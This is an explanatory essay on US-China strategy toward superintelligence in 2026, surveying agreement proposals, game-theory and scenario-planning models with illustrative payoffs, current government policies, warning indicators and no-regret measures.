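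The most ambitious plan for an agreement is AI Futures' *AI 2040*, by some of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Under this plan, the world would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. States would also deliberately enter a system of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which they can destroy each other's computing power. Nobody would have a lead to exploit, which would remove the incentive to race.

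Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, has also written in favour of arms control. Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026) summarises an October essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen of Oxford. They suggest limits on models that are too capable at cyberattack or biological design, and conditions that models must meet before release, but admit that supervision would be difficult.

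Verification is the main weakness of every such agreement. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to rule out a secret AI project they would have to track most of a country's advanced chips. States would also gain the most from cheating when a small lead could become decisive, which is the situation the agreement is meant to prevent.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study when the United States and China might cooperate. In the simplest version, both would gain most from cooperating, but whatever one state does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become worthwhile when the model includes risks that build up and threaten everybody, such as losing control of AI.

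An example with invented payoffs shows why. Each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so sabotage is the better choice whatever the other side does. Now suppose each decision to sabotage also lowers *both* sides' payoffs by 2, because it makes a global catastrophe more likely. A lone saboteur gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. If the other side sabotages, a state gets −3 by doing the same and −2 by cooperating. Cooperation is now better in both cases, but only because both sides believe in the shared danger.

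In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) doubts that the two countries agree on that yet. He recommends limited cooperation that requires neither trust nor consensus. A model that helps terrorists make weapons is dangerous to both countries, whichever one built it.

### Planning for several futures

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, recommends keeping as many of these options open as possible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the strategy, which RAND calls "Freedom of Action". The United States would pay now for things it might need later, such as AI safety research, better intelligence on foreign AI, ways to verify an agreement and plans for emergencies. RAND says the right choice depends on the answers to five questions:

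1. How soon will AI become so dangerous that its risks outweigh its benefits?
2. Can people and advanced AI systems coexist in a stable way?
3. Can people cooperate to hold back AI development?
4. Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage?
5. Can a state suppress AI programmes at home or in rival countries?

RAND thinks acting alone may be sensible for the United States if a decisive advantage is possible and the country could keep it. If such an advantage is impossible, for example because the technology spreads too fast, nobody will be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world. RAND's seven strategies include American dominance, developing superintelligence jointly with China, a global moratorium, and hardened settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

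Keeping every option open is difficult because some of them conflict. Secrecy protects a lead but makes promises of restraint harder to check. A state that builds the means to destroy foreign data centres will have trouble convincing their owners that it prefers a treaty. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States has mostly chosen acceleration already, and compares this to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

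*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, offers a more practical way to test a policy. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the American government. They describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing to the frontier.

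| Superintelligence? | Easy to copy? | China racing? | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project and guard the technology closely |
| Yes | No | No | Protect the lead and go slowly enough to stay safe |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep up while strengthening defences |
| Yes | Yes | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences, or hold back |
| No | No | Yes | Invest steadily and get AI into wide use early |
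| No | No | No | Concentrate on safety and shared benefits |
| No | Yes | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| No | Yes | No | Compete on deployment, as with 5G networks |

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, then check how badly each policy would fail in the others. The second step matters because even the most likely world may be improbable. Suppose an official assigns a 60% chance to superintelligence, 70% to easy copying and 60% to China not racing, and treats the three as independent. The most likely world then has a probability of only 25% (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6), so a policy that works only in that world would have about a 75% chance of failing.

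### A worked choice

In another RAND model, the decision depends on how the perceived benefits of moving first compare with the perceived risks of accelerating. The same trade-off can be applied to three strategies. A state can *race*, putting all its effort into reaching the threshold first. It can *hedge*, staying close to the frontier while protecting itself and talking to its rivals. Or it can *restrain* itself, slowing its own development and promising not to seek dominance. The payoffs below are invented and leave out the risk of war.

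| Strategy | Threshold is near | Threshold is distant | No threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 | −10 | −30 |
| Hedge | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Restrain | −40 | 10 | 25 |

Racing brings a large benefit if the threshold is near and wastes money otherwise. Restraint is best if there is no threshold, because it saves money and calms rivals, but it is disastrous if a threshold exists and a rival reaches it first. Hedging avoids a terrible outcome in all of these cases.

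To compare the strategies, a planner multiplies each payoff by the probability of that case and adds the results. The last column applies if racing also brings a 5% chance that a rival attacks, with a payoff of −200.

| Near / distant / none | Race | Hedge | Restrain | Race, with a 5% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% / 80% | −19 | 12 | **17** | −28 |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 3 | **16** | 1 | −7 |
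| 60% / 20% / 20% | **28** | 18 | −17 | 17 |

Without the risk of war, the best choice moves from restraint to hedging to racing as a near threshold becomes more likely. In the last row, a 5% chance of war is enough to make hedging slightly better than racing.

The next table shows how confident a planner would need to be that the threshold is near for racing to be better than hedging, assuming the other two cases are equally likely.

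| Chance that racing provokes war | Required probability of a near threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47% |
| 5% | 62% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 15% | 98% |

The rival reacts to what it believes, so racing can provoke a war even if there is no threshold. Hedging might also provoke a nervous rival, and in that case the figures in the left column roughly represent the *extra* risk from racing.

The payoff of 60 for racing towards a near threshold also depends on a judgement about the chance of failure. It could be the average of an 80% chance of success worth 150 and a 20% chance of defeat or loss of control worth −300. If the chance of failure is 30% instead, the average drops to 15, and hedging is better even if the threshold is certainly near. A planner with different payoffs would get different results, but anyone who recommends racing has to believe that the threshold is near, the risk of war is low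 and the chance of keeping control is good.

### What governments are doing

American policy mixes racing with attempts to control the most powerful models. The National Security Strategy says AI "will decide the future of military power", as CSIS notes. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, calls for an "AI-first" force that can use the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend) because the Pentagon considers them smaller than the risks of moving too slowly.

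The Pentagon has also changed its vocabulary, and now calls itself the Department of War. Its earlier policies used "responsible AI" to mean reliable systems under appropriate human judgement, while the January memo uses the phrase mainly for models without ideological "tuning". The memo also requires contracts to allow any lawful use of a model. Inkstick's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics* links these contract terms to the Pentagon's decision to name Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

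Civilian officials have taken more control over AI model releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

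The government can therefore take a model off the market quickly. But access before release doesn't help with a model that a company never plans to release, and such a model could give its owner a large hidden lead.

On 4 October President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Nearly all of these strategies require tracking foreign AI programmes, which an intelligence chief is well placed to do. Trump's position on regulation is unclear. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

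China puts more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which applications matter as much as the best models. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. But China is short of advanced chips, so it has good reason to stress applications whatever it believes about superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States got there first.

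The two governments have been talking about AI since Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but they haven't settled the dispute over distillation. Singer wrote in September that the two countries still couldn't agree on AI's most serious risks, let alone how to manage them.

### What a planner could watch

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to track the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying, and changes in Chinese investment. A Hoover Institution paper (2026) lists things that are easier to count, including the computing power available for running models, advanced chip factories, and the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. The table adds signs related to particular weapons and to rivals' beliefs.

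| What to watch | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster and faster without a matching increase in chips | AI is speeding up its own development |
| Rivals take longer to match new abilities on unpublished tests | The leader has more time to use its lead |
| One state gains many more chips for running models | It can put more AI agents to work on military problems |
| Companies keep their best models private for longer | The real lead may be larger than the public one |
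| Models take over test networks that have human defenders | A disarming cyberattack is becoming more feasible |
| A navy's AI repeatedly finds its own submarines in open-ocean trials | Retaliatory forces are becoming vulnerable |
| New designs reach military units in months instead of years | Production is no longer slowing the leader down much |
| China moves scarce chips from applications to one huge training run | China has started to race |
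| A rival disperses its data centres or puts more nuclear forces on alert | It may believe the threshold is near |

Some of these signs would come too late or stay secret. A navy that could find submarines would be unlikely to announce it, so other states would do better to test their own submarines against the best sensors and AI they have.

A single sign that the threshold is near is weak evidence. Suppose the sign appears 90% of the time if the threshold is near and 20% of the time if it isn't, and a planner initially puts the chance that it's near at 10%. Seeing the sign raises this to 33%. A second, independent sign of the same quality raises it to 69%. Real signs aren't independent, since one better model could produce several at once, so the second sign should raise the estimate to less than 69%.

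The strength of evidence a planner needs depends on the action being considered. A probability of 33% is easily high enough to justify building decoys or moving a few more submarines out to sea, but far too low to justify bombing a data centre.

### What is worth doing in any case

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible strategies to find "no-regret" steps that make sense under all of them. Replacing weak encryption is an obvious candidate because it threatens nobody and protects a state against a secret mathematical breakthrough, a future quantum computer and ordinary spies with better tools.

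Protecting retaliatory forces is nearly as safe a choice. A state can keep more submarines at sea, build decoys and add backup communications, so that its leaders never have to fire within minutes of a warning. A backup radio link is less likely to alarm a rival than a hundred new missile launchers. Each side also benefits if the other's deterrent is secure, because a rival that is confident in its deterrent is less likely to panic.

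Repairing old software and keeping manual controls for power, water and military supplies would help defend against criminals today and a disarming cyberattack later. Better tests of frontier models would also help, because a government needs to know what the models can do whether it wants to race, regulate or negotiate.

The value of other popular measures depends on how quickly rivals can catch up. Tight controls on chip exports are valuable if copying is hard, but they achieve little if China builds good chips of its own. Guarding models against theft is worth a lot to a state with a long lead, but much less if rivals can soon reach the same level by themselves.

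Governments also need a plan for when a company or a rival announces something that looks decisive. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) points out that national security leaders rarely get to choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 overturned President George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad. If officials have already agreed who will test an alarming claim about AI and who will call Beijing, they are less likely to act on a rumour.
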